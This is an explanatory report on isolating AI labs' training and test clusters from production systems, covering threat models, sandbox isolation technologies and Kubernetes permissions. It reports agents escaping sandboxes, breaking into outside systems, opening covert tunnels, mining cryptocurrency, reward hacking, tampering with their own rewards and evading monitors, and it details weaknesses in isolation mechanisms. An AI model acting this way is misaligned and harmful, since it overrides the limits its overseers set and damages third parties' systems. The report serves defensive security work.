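# Separating AI Training and Testing Infrastructure from Production Systems

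## What is separated from what inside an AI lab?

Companies that build AI models run two broad kinds of computer system. The research environment is the set of clusters and services on which a lab trains, tests and experiments with its models. A production system serves real users or holds their data. Separating the two means arranging machines, network connections and permissions so that an accident, an intruder or a misbehaving model on one side does not affect the other. Software companies kept test machines apart from live ones long before large AI models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from those companies. The subject drew attention well beyond security departments in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

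### The systems of a lab

A model's training starts with pretraining, in which thousands of processors work through a fixed body of text for weeks and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Labs store the weights as files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The AI company Reflection pretrained its model Beam, which has about 501 billion weights, on 6,144 graphics processors (GPUs) in under four weeks, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining poses a fairly low security risk. The cluster holds valuable weights, but it runs code that the lab's own staff chose, and the unfinished model has no tools and issues no commands.

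In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. In much of this training, the model works as an agent, running commands and using tools over many steps. The lab therefore gives each attempt a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for running unvetted code. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs at this stage and had 110,000 attempts in progress at once. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs. The service ran on a cluster that also carried other teams' workloads (programs or jobs, such as training runs or tests).

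Capability tests use much the same equipment as training. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that, before July 2026, a single service supplied the environments for both. Each run got its own container, an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. The agent might have a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. In some tests, the model tries to break into computer systems. Staff turn off the filters that would block such work in the product, because they want to know the most the model can do.

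Employees' coding agents are harder to assign to one environment. An engineer's agent typically works with some of the engineer's own access, which may include internal code and tools, and the code it writes may end up in production. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists internal use of the company's frontier models among its highest-risk workloads, alongside its largest reinforcement-learning runs, because both can combine a very capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

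OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) places model weights inside the research environment, in storage accounts that a researcher can open only with approval from more than one person and only for a limited time. The production services are the servers that run released models, the classifiers that screen their inputs and outputs, and the databases of accounts and conversations. The servers need the weights of the models they run, so the weights of released models exist on both sides of the boundary, while those of unreleased models should exist only on the research side.

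### Three planes

A workload can affect another system by sharing a machine with it, by sending it traffic, or by presenting a credential it accepts. Engineers can therefore separate the two by machine, by network, or by credentials.

The compute plane concerns what runs on which machine. Two workloads may run on separate hardware, in separate virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own kernel) on shared hardware, or in containers that share a single kernel. The compute plane also includes the control plane, the management software that controls what runs on a cluster and with which permissions. This software can run far from the machines it manages. In CNCF's *OpenAI* (2018), a case study from the foundation behind the cluster manager Kubernetes, OpenAI's head of infrastructure described machines in the company's own data centres whose control planes ran in Microsoft's cloud.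 Some teams ran their experiments on whichever cluster had free capacity, so by then the research environment was defined more by configuration than by location.

The network plane covers which addresses a workload can reach and which can reach it. By 2024, OpenAI blocked traffic leaving its research environment (egress) unless the destination was on an approved list. The credential plane covers the passwords, tokens and keys that a workload holds or can obtain, and therefore which identities it can assume.

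A boundary in one plane can be undermined by weaknesses in the other two. Amazon's engineers had blocked outbound network traffic from some sandboxes in their own service, but the program that accepted commands inside each sandbox required no credential. Yan and colleagues report that, in a live check, an unrelated workload on the cluster issued commands inside those sandboxes. If it had done so where the tests ran, it could have changed the files and therefore the score. The engineers fixed this by giving each sandbox a separate token and restricting who could connect.

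A gap in the network plane can also become a gap in the credential plane. A machine in the cloud can usually get temporary credentials from the instance metadata service, which has a fixed local address. A sandbox that can send traffic to that address may therefore obtain the identity of the machine it runs on. Amazon's outbound rule blocks this route, but only for sandboxes that have the rule. Code that breaks out of its container onto the host may also be able to ignore network rules that applied only to the container. At OpenAI in July 2026, the containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal store of software packages that was connected to the internet.

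Credentials can also limit the damage if another safeguard fails. Amazon's service runs under an account that can create and delete sandboxes in its own part of the cluster but cannot create network policies. Someone who stole that account could start many sandboxes but could not use it to change the cluster's network policies.

### One coding task from start to score

The Amazon paper gives enough detail to follow how the system handles a single task, fixing a bug in existing software.

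1. An agent worker, a process inside the training job, receives the task: a description of the fault, a code repository fixed at a certain version, a container image with the right software installed, and a set of tests.
2. The worker acquires a sandbox. The request goes to the Kubernetes API server, where programs called admission webhooks vet it. A scheduler then picks one of the cluster's ordinary, non-GPU machines, a network plugin assigns an address, and the machine fetches the image unless it already has a copy.
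3. Model and sandbox take turns. The worker sends its calls to the model through a local proxy, and passes each command that comes back to the program inside the sandbox. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, the sandbox spent 74 to 91 per cent of its life waiting for the model.
4. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch. It leaves out files that configure the tests, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass them.
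5. The trainer applies the patch in a second sandbox made from the same image, restores the official tests and runs them. The result becomes the reward.
6. The service deletes both sandboxes, again through the API server.
7. The worker sends the reward to the learner, the part of the job that updates the weights on its own GPUs.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a similar system for coding agents, in which the trainer completes the loop by sending the updated weights back to the inference servers, the GPUs that run the model during training. At Reflection, such an update took 12 seconds. During reinforcement learning, the weights therefore move between machines throughout the day, within a system that also runs thousands of untrusted programs.

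Only two small sandboxes in this sequence run code that the model wrote. Everything else supports them, and much of it is shared. Amazon's team also uses the API server, webhooks, name service and pod network for other workloads. Yan and colleagues trust the trainer, the graders and the control plane, and treat model-written code and other people's workloads as untrusted. That division is reasonable, but the untrusted code still shares a kernel with its neighbours, and Yan and colleagues do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour.

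Labs also differ on where the agent's software runs, which determines what traffic the network boundary must allow. At Amazon, the worker runs outside the sandbox and connects to it, so the sandbox needs no outgoing traffic except replies. In *LEGO-RL*, the agent software runs inside the sandbox, so its calls to the model must leave the sandbox to reach an inference server. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a third arrangement, in which sandboxes and GPUs are in separate network domains and a hub holds each complete request before forwarding it between them. The hub's stated purpose is reliable delivery, but a single crossing point should also be easier to guard than many.

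### The older rule

The general idea is not new. The international security standard ISO/IEC 27001, in the edition ANSI dates to 25 October 2022, includes control 8.31. Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments* gives its wording: "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured." High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.31 Separation of Development, Test and Production Environments* describes its purpose as protecting production and its data from compromise by development and test work.

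The American counterpart is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53, 2020), a catalogue from NIST, the US standards institute. Its control CM-4(1) directs organisations to analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the live one. The test environment must be "physically or logically separate and distinct from the operational environment", so that testing does not affect live operations and live information does not inadvertently end up in the test system. Where the separation is only logical, the organisation decides how strong the mechanism has to be.

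Public bodies have written this separation into their own standards. Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments (SS-08-031)*, which covers that US state's computer systems, requires logical or physical separation and different passwords for the two environments, and it bars developers from production except for monitored troubleshooting. The older rule therefore already covered passwords and developer access as well as the systems themselves.

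The conventional separation between test and production systems assumes that production matters more. On a typical software project, the test system holds unfinished code and, if people are careful, made-up data. If it is destroyed, the developers lose a week of work. Production serves the customers and brings in the money, so the boundary mostly protects production from the test system.

That assumption fails in an AI lab. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that unreleased weights were "paramount to protect" among the assets in its research infrastructure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) groups the valuable assets of research and production together. The security measures it describes include reducing the number of accounts with standing access (permission that stays in force even when unused) to systems that contain "model weights or customer data".

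The research side also runs the most capable models, since a lab tests models before releasing them and never releases some of them. It often runs them with fewer restraints, and OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often lack the safeguards that surround its products, such as safety classifiers. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure outside the scope of its task. With the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, the rate could fall below one per cent of the rate under the lighter set-up typical of research. The exact figure deserves some caution, because OpenAI was testing its own product with a test it had just devised. But if it is even roughly right, a lab's models are most dangerous on the research side, which the older rule treats as expendable.

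Production is also a high-value target, because a breach there exposes other people's conversations. NIST's control SA-3(1), which CSC-ESA reproduces, calls for protecting preproduction environments "commensurate with risk". On a sensible reading, a cluster full of unreleased weights needs at least as much protection as production. The habit of running test systems loosely needs to change more than the text of the standards does.

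### What has to cross

A lab cannot cut every connection between research and production and still have a product, because on release day it has to copy the finished weights from the research side to the servers that customers use. For a model of Beam's size, that file is roughly 500 gigabytes at one byte per number, a common format for serving models. A rule that blocked every transfer of that kind would prevent the launch as well as theft, so the controls at the boundary have to distinguish authorised copies from stolen ones.

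Labs also move code into production, including the software that runs the model, the classifiers, and the tools through which customers' agents act. The older standards offer useful controls for this. NIST describes one that requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change to selected parts of a system, and another that limits who may change anything in production. OpenAI required more than one person to approve code before it merged into the branch from which its teams deployed research infrastructure. Coding agents make this kind of approval somewhat harder because they can write changes faster than people can read them. Anthropic has added automated review of infrastructure changes before they merge.

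User data and logs move in the other direction. A lab needs records of real use to learn from how people use its model or to find out why a released model misbehaved. Some of these records reach training through public sources. Reflection, for example, drew prompts from WildChat, a published collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. When the records come from a lab's own production systems, NIST's control SA-3(2), again in the copy from CSC-ESA, requires the preproduction environment to be protected at the same level as the live data in it. A research cluster that takes in customers' conversations therefore has the same duties to those customers as production does, in addition to protecting the weights it already holds.

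## Whom or what is the boundary meant to stop?

Before choosing controls, security engineers write a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what access they start with and what they want. The boundary between a lab's research environment and its production systems has to guard against three kinds of threat. An outside intruder breaks into whichever side is easier and tries to reach the other from there. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, misuses access that the lab granted. An AI agent goes further than the lab intended while doing a task the lab gave it. A login page that keeps out an intruder won't stop an employee or an agent, because both already have access.

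| | Outside intruder | Insider | Agent that exceeds its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | None, or a stolen login, or a flaw in an exposed service | A valid account, a badge, knowledge of where things are | A command shell, plus whatever network routes and credentials its environment offers |
| Goal | Money, secrets or disruption | Personal gain, a grievance, another employer | Finishing the task or scoring well, with harm as a by-product |
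| Speed | Hours with AI agents, often weeks without | Weeks or months | Seconds per command, day and night |
| Numbers | A few people, each perhaps running many agents | Usually one, occasionally a small group | Sometimes more than 100,000 copies at once |
| Does punishment deter? | Weakly, and hardly at all across hostile borders | Often | No |
| Controls that help most | Few exposed services, strong logins, barriers between internal systems, fast shut-off | Narrow permissions, approval by a second person, limits on copying, logs | A sealed sandbox, no outbound traffic, no useful credentials inside, solvable tasks, automatic stops |

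Intruders range from amateur hackers to intelligence services, so RAND, an American research institute, grades a lab's security by the strongest attacker it could withstand.

### The outside intruder

An intruder can use access to one system to gain access to others, which security engineers call lateral movement. Someone who wants unreleased weights can therefore start by breaking into a system far from them. A flaw in a public product might give an intruder a path to the research clusters, and a poorly secured test service might give one to customers' data. Separation is supposed to make moving to the next system as hard as breaking into the first.

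In the best recent example, the intrusion began outside both environments. On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders probe its systems and report what they find. Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing and overstated what the findings mean for national security.

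Anthropic says the agents never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. It acknowledged that some customers' contact and account details were exposed, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. If that is right, the 12 hours cover only the route that worked, and the intruder did what the threat model predicts by giving up on a well-defended target and moving to a weaker one.

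The incident does not show that the barrier around the weights can withstand an attack. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity, the company shut off access the same day, and Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so it is unknown what the same agents could have done with another week and no restraint. Staff sometimes paste passwords and internal addresses into chat messages, and a thief would have searched the Slack messages for them. If a lab separates research from production but overlooks its sales and HR systems, an intruder can start from those instead.

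The case also bears on how fast attackers can work and how many there may be. Cathedral was a few months old. Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. The company said that agents can now do "the work of entire teams of experienced hackers" and that less experienced groups may be able to attempt attacks on that scale (quoted in Fortune by Smith, 2025). A lab that relies on an analyst reading yesterday's alerts is therefore likely to face faster attackers than it has planned for, whereas a blocked network route works the same at any speed.

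Suppliers and contractors make the distinction between outsiders and insiders less clear, because an outsider who uses a contractor's access looks like the contractor in the lab's logs. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering only to selected users. One security specialist told SiliconANGLE (2026) that this "just required a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

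### The insider

Employees are hard to defend against because they have legitimate reasons to cross boundaries. In three cases from AI companies, the aims were to copy secrets, to sabotage other people's work, and to listen in.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the original charges, which alleged that he was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the time. According to the 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the notes program on his work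 laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Police arrested him the following March.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On 20 August a federal judge threw out part of that verdict, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge acquitted him of espionage because there was too little evidence that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret conviction. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing against the remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company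 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge's phrase helped Ding in court, but it should worry a security team, because a disorganised employee removed secrets from one of the world's best-defended companies for eleven months. Separating production from research would not have hindered him, because he took documents from the side where he worked. Google could have hindered him by giving him access to fewer documents or by blocking uploads from work machines to personal accounts. A limit on outgoing volume protects model weights much better than designs, because the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a few thousand pages easily pass for ordinary office traffic.

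The second case concerns sabotage. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It disputed online reports of damage to a run on more than 8,000 GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars, calling them seriously exaggerated. In November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said the interference did not affect its commercial projects, online services or main large models. If so, the separation between research and production contained the damage, but the separation between different researchers' jobs failed. This account comes from ByteDance itself, which had an incentive to play down its losses.

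An OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding an audio recorder in the executives' conference room. Staff found it on 30 September 2026, plugged into a USB port behind the television, and police arrested him on 9 October. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room and had earlier used a workplace tool to ask about buildings, calendars and where the leadership sat. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and goes on trial on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

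The espionage theory has weakened since the arrest. On 24 November a judge granted bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) reports that the defence's motion for release cites an admission by prosecutors that they had found no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Whatever the jury decides, separating machines, networks and credentials does nothing to stop a recorder that stores sound on a memory card, because it needs no login and sends no network traffic. Guarding against such a device takes locks, cameras and physical searches, including behind the television.

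Fear of prison or of losing a career probably deters some insiders, but not all. Ding faced up to 10 years in prison for each trade-secret count and 15 for each espionage count, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and he was evidently not deterred. Court cases are a biased sample, though, because an employee who considers stealing and decides against it leaves no record. Most people with access to valuable secrets never steal them, and fear for their careers is probably part of the reason. Insiders who do steal also worry about discovery, so they work slowly and take small amounts, which gives a company that keeps its logs for months time to use them.

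### The agent that exceeds its task

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an example of the third threat, which Alibaba's researchers encountered while training ROME, a model for coding and other work with tools. The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

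In one episode the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, an encrypted connection that begins inside the network and then lets the machine at the other end send commands back in. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. The agent had also used training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for either. The researchers interpret both as side effects of reinforcement learning, during which the model found steps that seemed useful for reaching its goal. This explanation is plausible for the tunnel and the probing but less convincing for the mining, since it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would raise a score on a coding task.

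ROME is relevant to boundary design in two ways. The alarm came from a firewall outside the agent's environment, while the training software raised none. The team also could not tell for a while whether its own model or an outside intruder was responsible, and a network rule that checks what traffic does, regardless of who is behind it, was useful before they knew.

An agent can do this kind of damage without wanting to harm anyone. Suppose that a permitted method solves a task with probability q and a forbidden one with probability p, and that the grader checks only the final answer. Reinforcement learning then favours the forbidden method whenever p is greater than q. If the task is by mistake impossible by any permitted method, perhaps because the server that the agent should examine is switched off, then q is zero and a forbidden method with any chance of success is favoured. An agent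 that stops and reports the fault scores nothing. Once an agent succeeds by cheating, training makes it more likely to cheat on the next attempt. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend.

Faulty tasks are common. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution before testing starts, because an agent that cannot solve a challenge as intended will often look for another way to complete it.

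Anthropic also tested whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks misbehaves in other settings. Its researchers trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. They then put it in simulated incidents where a second model made up the results of every command. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It also tampered with its own reward, and in some runs it gave advice on building biological weapons because a grader seemed likely to reward it. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything comparable.

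The comparison with the untrained version makes this good evidence that reward hacking can cause the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens in practice, since a normal training run mixes the bad tasks with many sound ones, and no real system was at stake. But the result fits Anthropic's preliminary finding about its own incidents that summer, which was that its models were reckless, meaning willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow goal, and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. A model can have both traits without any plan against the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also in the middle of a test.

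An agent with no hostile goal may go after anything that seems to block its task, including a package repository or a stranger's website. A list of the lab's most valuable assets is therefore a poor guide to what it will target. Such a list is more useful against a thief, who heads for the weights or the customer database, because the lab can concentrate its defenses there.

### Is an agent an insider?

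People often advise treating agents like employees who might go wrong. This advice has a lot of merit, because both start inside the network with valid permissions, so defences at its outer edge miss them. Anthropic already groups the two, since its drive to cut standing access covered both human and automated accounts.

Two old principles apply under this comparison. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. An agent that fixes a bug needs the repository and the tests but not a key to the cluster, and it cannot misuse a key it never has. Separation of duties means that no single person can complete a sensitive action alone. Amazon's second sandbox for scoring patches applies the same idea, because the agent that writes a patch does not also control the scoring.

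But the comparison with employees fails because the numbers are so much larger in training. Reflection had 110,000 attempts in progress at once. Suppose the chance that any one attempt does something dangerous is one in 100,000, which would be an excellent record for an employee. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous act among them is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^110,000, or about two in three. That is the risk for one batch, and another starts as soon as it ends. A company can accept a small risk from each employee because it has only a few thousand of them. A lab running this many attempts has to assume that the model will try to cross the boundary in at least one of them.

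The attempts are not really independent either, because they share the same weights. Human insiders do sometimes work together. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes an indictment of three engineers for conspiring to steal from Google and others. But conspirators have to find one another, and each of them could turn the others in. Two copies of a model don't need to recruit each other, because if one misclassifies a command as harmless, the other will probably make the same mistake without any communication between them. So a lab that has one copy write a change and another approve it loses most of the benefit of separation of duties. A person, a quite different model, or a fixed rule would be a better second check.

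Copies also learn from one another, whereas an employee who finds a security gap is usually the only one who knows about it. Reinforcement learning is designed to make a trick that scores in one attempt more likely in every later one. Agents that can write to the same files or services could share discoveries even sooner.

An agent can't be punished with the loss of a career or liberty. The nearest substitute is to lower its score when a monitor catches it, but that may teach the model to avoid the monitor instead of the offence. Anthropic altered the classifier that monitors its training tasks so as not to reward evasion. Written instructions do have some effect, though they work more by guiding the agent than by deterring it, and Anthropic now wants every test prompt to state what is out of bounds.

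The advice to treat agents as insiders can also make a lab too hesitant to impose strict controls. No employer could record every keystroke of its engineers, read their private reasoning, or halt each command until a machine had approved it. A lab can do all of this to an agent, though it is expensive. Anthropic also advises testers to have the model examine its sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real test begins.

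The comparison suits an engineer's coding agent fairly well, since that agent needs access to real systems and the sensible question is how much. A model in a hacking test with its safety filters off is better compared to malicious software under study in a laboratory. The analyst assumes that the malware will try whatever it can reach, and so concentrates on isolating the machine it runs on instead of deciding how far to trust the software or which permissions to give it on the office network.

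## How is code that a model runs kept off the machine beneath it?

An agent's sandbox runs on a physical machine, usually next to other sandboxes. The most important part of that machine to protect from code in the sandbox is the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the processor, memory, disks and network card, so code that takes it over controls everything else on the machine. An ordinary program cannot operate the hardware directly. To read a file, it makes a system call, which switches the processor from the program's code to the kernel's, and the kernel reads the file.

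Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel receives that call and how much other software sits between the program and the disk. The table lists the arrangements from weakest to strongest, using the example of an agent that reads one source file.

| Arrangement | What receives the system call | What must be free of exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | The host machine's kernel | All the kernel code the program can reach, and every privileged program on the machine |
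| Container | The host's kernel, with extra checks | The same kernel code, minus whatever filters block, and the software that sets up containers |
| Container with gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Either gVisor's kernel or the host's, since an attacker needs a flaw in both |
| MicroVM | A complete kernel inside the virtual machine | The hypervisor and the code that imitates a disk and a network card |
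| Dedicated host | Any of the above | The management software and network that connect this machine to others |
| Separate cluster or cloud account | Any of the above | The cloud provider's isolation and account system, and any links the lab leaves in place |

### From a plain process to a microVM

When an ordinary process reads a file, the host's kernel checks whether the account that owns the process may read it, locates the data and has the disk driver fetch it. Two agents under the same account can read each other's files. Separate accounts help, but they rely on the kernel, a very large body of code written mostly in C, which gVisor's *Security Model* describes as well suited to hardware but prone to security problems. A typical attack passes malformed arguments to a system call or runs several threads at once to trigger a race condition in the kernel.

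In a container, a program's request to read a file still goes through the same kernel, but the kernel makes more checks. Namespaces limit which files, processes and network connections are visible to the program. Control groups cap its memory and processor time, and a filter called seccomp blocks selected system calls. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company uses related tools to confine Claude Code on a user's computer. There the agent can read files but can write only inside its workspace, and it has no network access by default.

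The weakness is that the program can still call the kernel that enforces its limits. gVisor's developers write that such a workload is "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a competing product to promote, but Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* also rates containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines. Filters work best when engineers allow only the system calls that one program needs. That is hard for an agent, because nobody knows in advance which programs it will install and run.

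gVisor adds a second kernel, the Sentry, which runs on the host as an ordinary program with very few permissions. The Sentry intercepts the agent's file read and handles it with its own code. A helper process, the Gofer, opens the file on the host and passes back a handle, and the Sentry then makes its own read call to the host's kernel, with arguments it has constructed itself. Some calls never get that far. If a program requests its own process number, the Sentry answers from a list that it keeps.

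An attacker therefore has to break the Sentry first and then find a second flaw in the host's kernel that is reachable through the few system calls the Sentry may make. The two kernels share no code, and the Sentry is written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. gVisor's developers acknowledge that some risks remain. An attacker could exploit the software that launches containers so that it starts one without gVisor. Programs in neighbouring sandboxes can still leak information to each other through the processor's caches. An attacker could also exploit a vulnerable service on the host that the sandbox can reach over the network, which the Sentry would not prevent.

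OpenAI was using gVisor for some higher-risk research tasks in 2024, according to its description of its research clusters, and Anthropic uses it when Claude runs code on the claude.ai website. However, gVisor complicates tests of whether a model can escape. METR, a group that tests AI models, explains why in *Isolation Levels*, the isolation guide for its testing platform, Hawk. Some interfaces look more open inside gVisor than in a plain container. For example, an agent can write to a control file that can crash or restart an ordinary Linux machine, but the write reaches only gVisor's imitation, not the host. METR therefore advises scoring such a test by whether the agent reached the host.

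In a microVM, the agent's read goes to a complete Linux kernel that only that sandbox uses. This guest kernel sends a request to a simulated disk. The processor then leaves the virtual machine and passes control to the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A companion program, the virtual machine monitor, finds the matching part of a file on the host and makes an ordinary read call to the host's kernel. An agent that takes over the guest kernel controls only its own sandbox. To go further, it has to attack the hypervisor or the simulated devices.

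AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* explains that Amazon's cloud division built the microVM software Firecracker because older virtualization technology did not suit short-lived jobs that start on demand. Kata Containers puts a pod, the Kubernetes unit of one or more containers, inside a small virtual machine, and a cluster can manage that pod like any other. Sellers of agent tools have also adopted virtualization. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives every coding agent its own microVM, and NVIDIA recommends virtualization to separate an agent's kernel from the host's.

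A microVM may not always isolate code better than gVisor. gVisor's developers argue that code imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the virtual machine monitor often runs without a sandbox of its own. Yet their own introduction calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". The usual ranking of virtual machines above gVisor seems right for a microVM with few imitated devices and a confined monitor, but doubtful for a general-purpose virtual machine with dozens of features switched on. METR's strictest setting uses microVMs where an installation has been configured to run them and gVisor elsewhere, so METR evidently considers either adequate for most risky tests.

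Strong isolation also hides the agent from the people guarding it. Business customers asked Anthropic why their security software could not see inside Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs code in a virtual machine. The software could detect only one opaque process, because the isolation that contained Claude also blocked monitoring. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. METR is stricter with its Kata microVMs. On the two more restricted of its three network settings, the system records each program inside the sandbox before letting it start. In one measurement, this slowed a loop that launched programs one after another from about 410 starts a second to about 35.

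Anthropic says the standard components it uses, namely hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor, have been dependable across its products, while a network proxy it wrote itself broke. This is limited evidence that standard components are seldom the first to fail, because it covers one company over two years, and most of the agents were doing office work or programming, not looking for kernel flaws. Still, engineers with limited time for review would do well to spend it on code they recently wrote themselves.

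### Dedicated machines and separate clusters

A dedicated host limits what else an attacker finds on the machine, though the read still reaches the disk the same way. Someone who escapes from a container on a machine reserved for one team gets only that team's containers and files. But the machine still belongs to a cluster, and the Kubernetes documentation warns that a skilled attacker could use the permissions of the kubelet, the management program on each machine, to move to workloads on other machines.

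A separate cluster removes that route because it has its own management software and credentials. A separate cloud account provides stronger isolation, since permissions in one account normally give no access to the other. Workloads in the two accounts may still share the cloud provider's hardware, in which case the provider's hypervisor separates them. For extreme cases, the Kubernetes documentation suggests giving each tenant its own cluster, possibly on dedicated hardware if virtual machines are not a strong enough boundary. The remaining routes are then the ones the lab opened on purpose, such as a shared package store or an administrator with access to both sides.

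### Administrator rights over the cluster

On a shared cluster, every pod starts the way Amazon's sandboxes did, with a description sent to the API server. The server checks the sender's identity and permissions before it applies any admission rules. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the scheduler then filters out machines that can't take the pod, such as those without enough free memory, scores the rest, and picks the one with the highest score. The kubelet on that machine then starts the pod's containers.

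Much of the isolation depends on the pod's description. Administrators reserve machines by marking them with a "taint", which keeps away every pod whose description lacks a matching "toleration". The description can also name a runtime. If it doesn't, the cluster uses its default, which often runs the pod as a plain container. A person or program that can freely edit the description can therefore remove the protection of a dedicated host or a gVisor kernel without attacking any kernel.

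Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes how a cluster administrator can do far more. An administrator can start a privileged pod and use it to take control of the machine, or mount the machine's disk in a pod and read other containers' data. Anyone allowed to list the cluster's stored secrets can also read their contents. Anyone with access to the kubelet's interface can run commands in every pod on a machine, bypassing both the audit log and the admission rules. Members of the built-in group system:masters skip all permission checks, and removing their assigned roles does not end that access.

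Anyone who can configure a sandbox can also disable it, so research and production workloads on one cluster are only as separate as its administrator accounts are secure. Even without administrator rights, anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace (a named subdivision of the cluster) can use the secrets and service accounts inside it. A trainer that creates thousands of sandboxes an hour needs this permission, so there is good reason to give the trainer a namespace that contains nothing else of value.

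METR designed Hawk assuming that a test's code can bypass every earlier check and submit pod descriptions directly to the API server. Hawk therefore inspects each description there, after other software has finished altering it, and rejects any field that METR has not reviewed. The sandboxes receive no token for the API server. METR acknowledges that the program that runs a test sits outside the sandbox and, if an attacker took it over, could still change the network policies in its own namespace.

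### What training clusters add

GPUs weaken the boundary between an agent and the kernel. A program uses a GPU by sending commands to a driver inside the kernel, mostly through ioctl, a system call so broad that gVisor's developers cite it as hard to filter safely. None of the hardened runtimes that Hawk offers gives a sandbox access to a GPU. If a test needs a GPU, the researcher has to request an exception, and the part that uses the GPU then runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel. METR advises compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approvals, or moving the test to dedicated machines.

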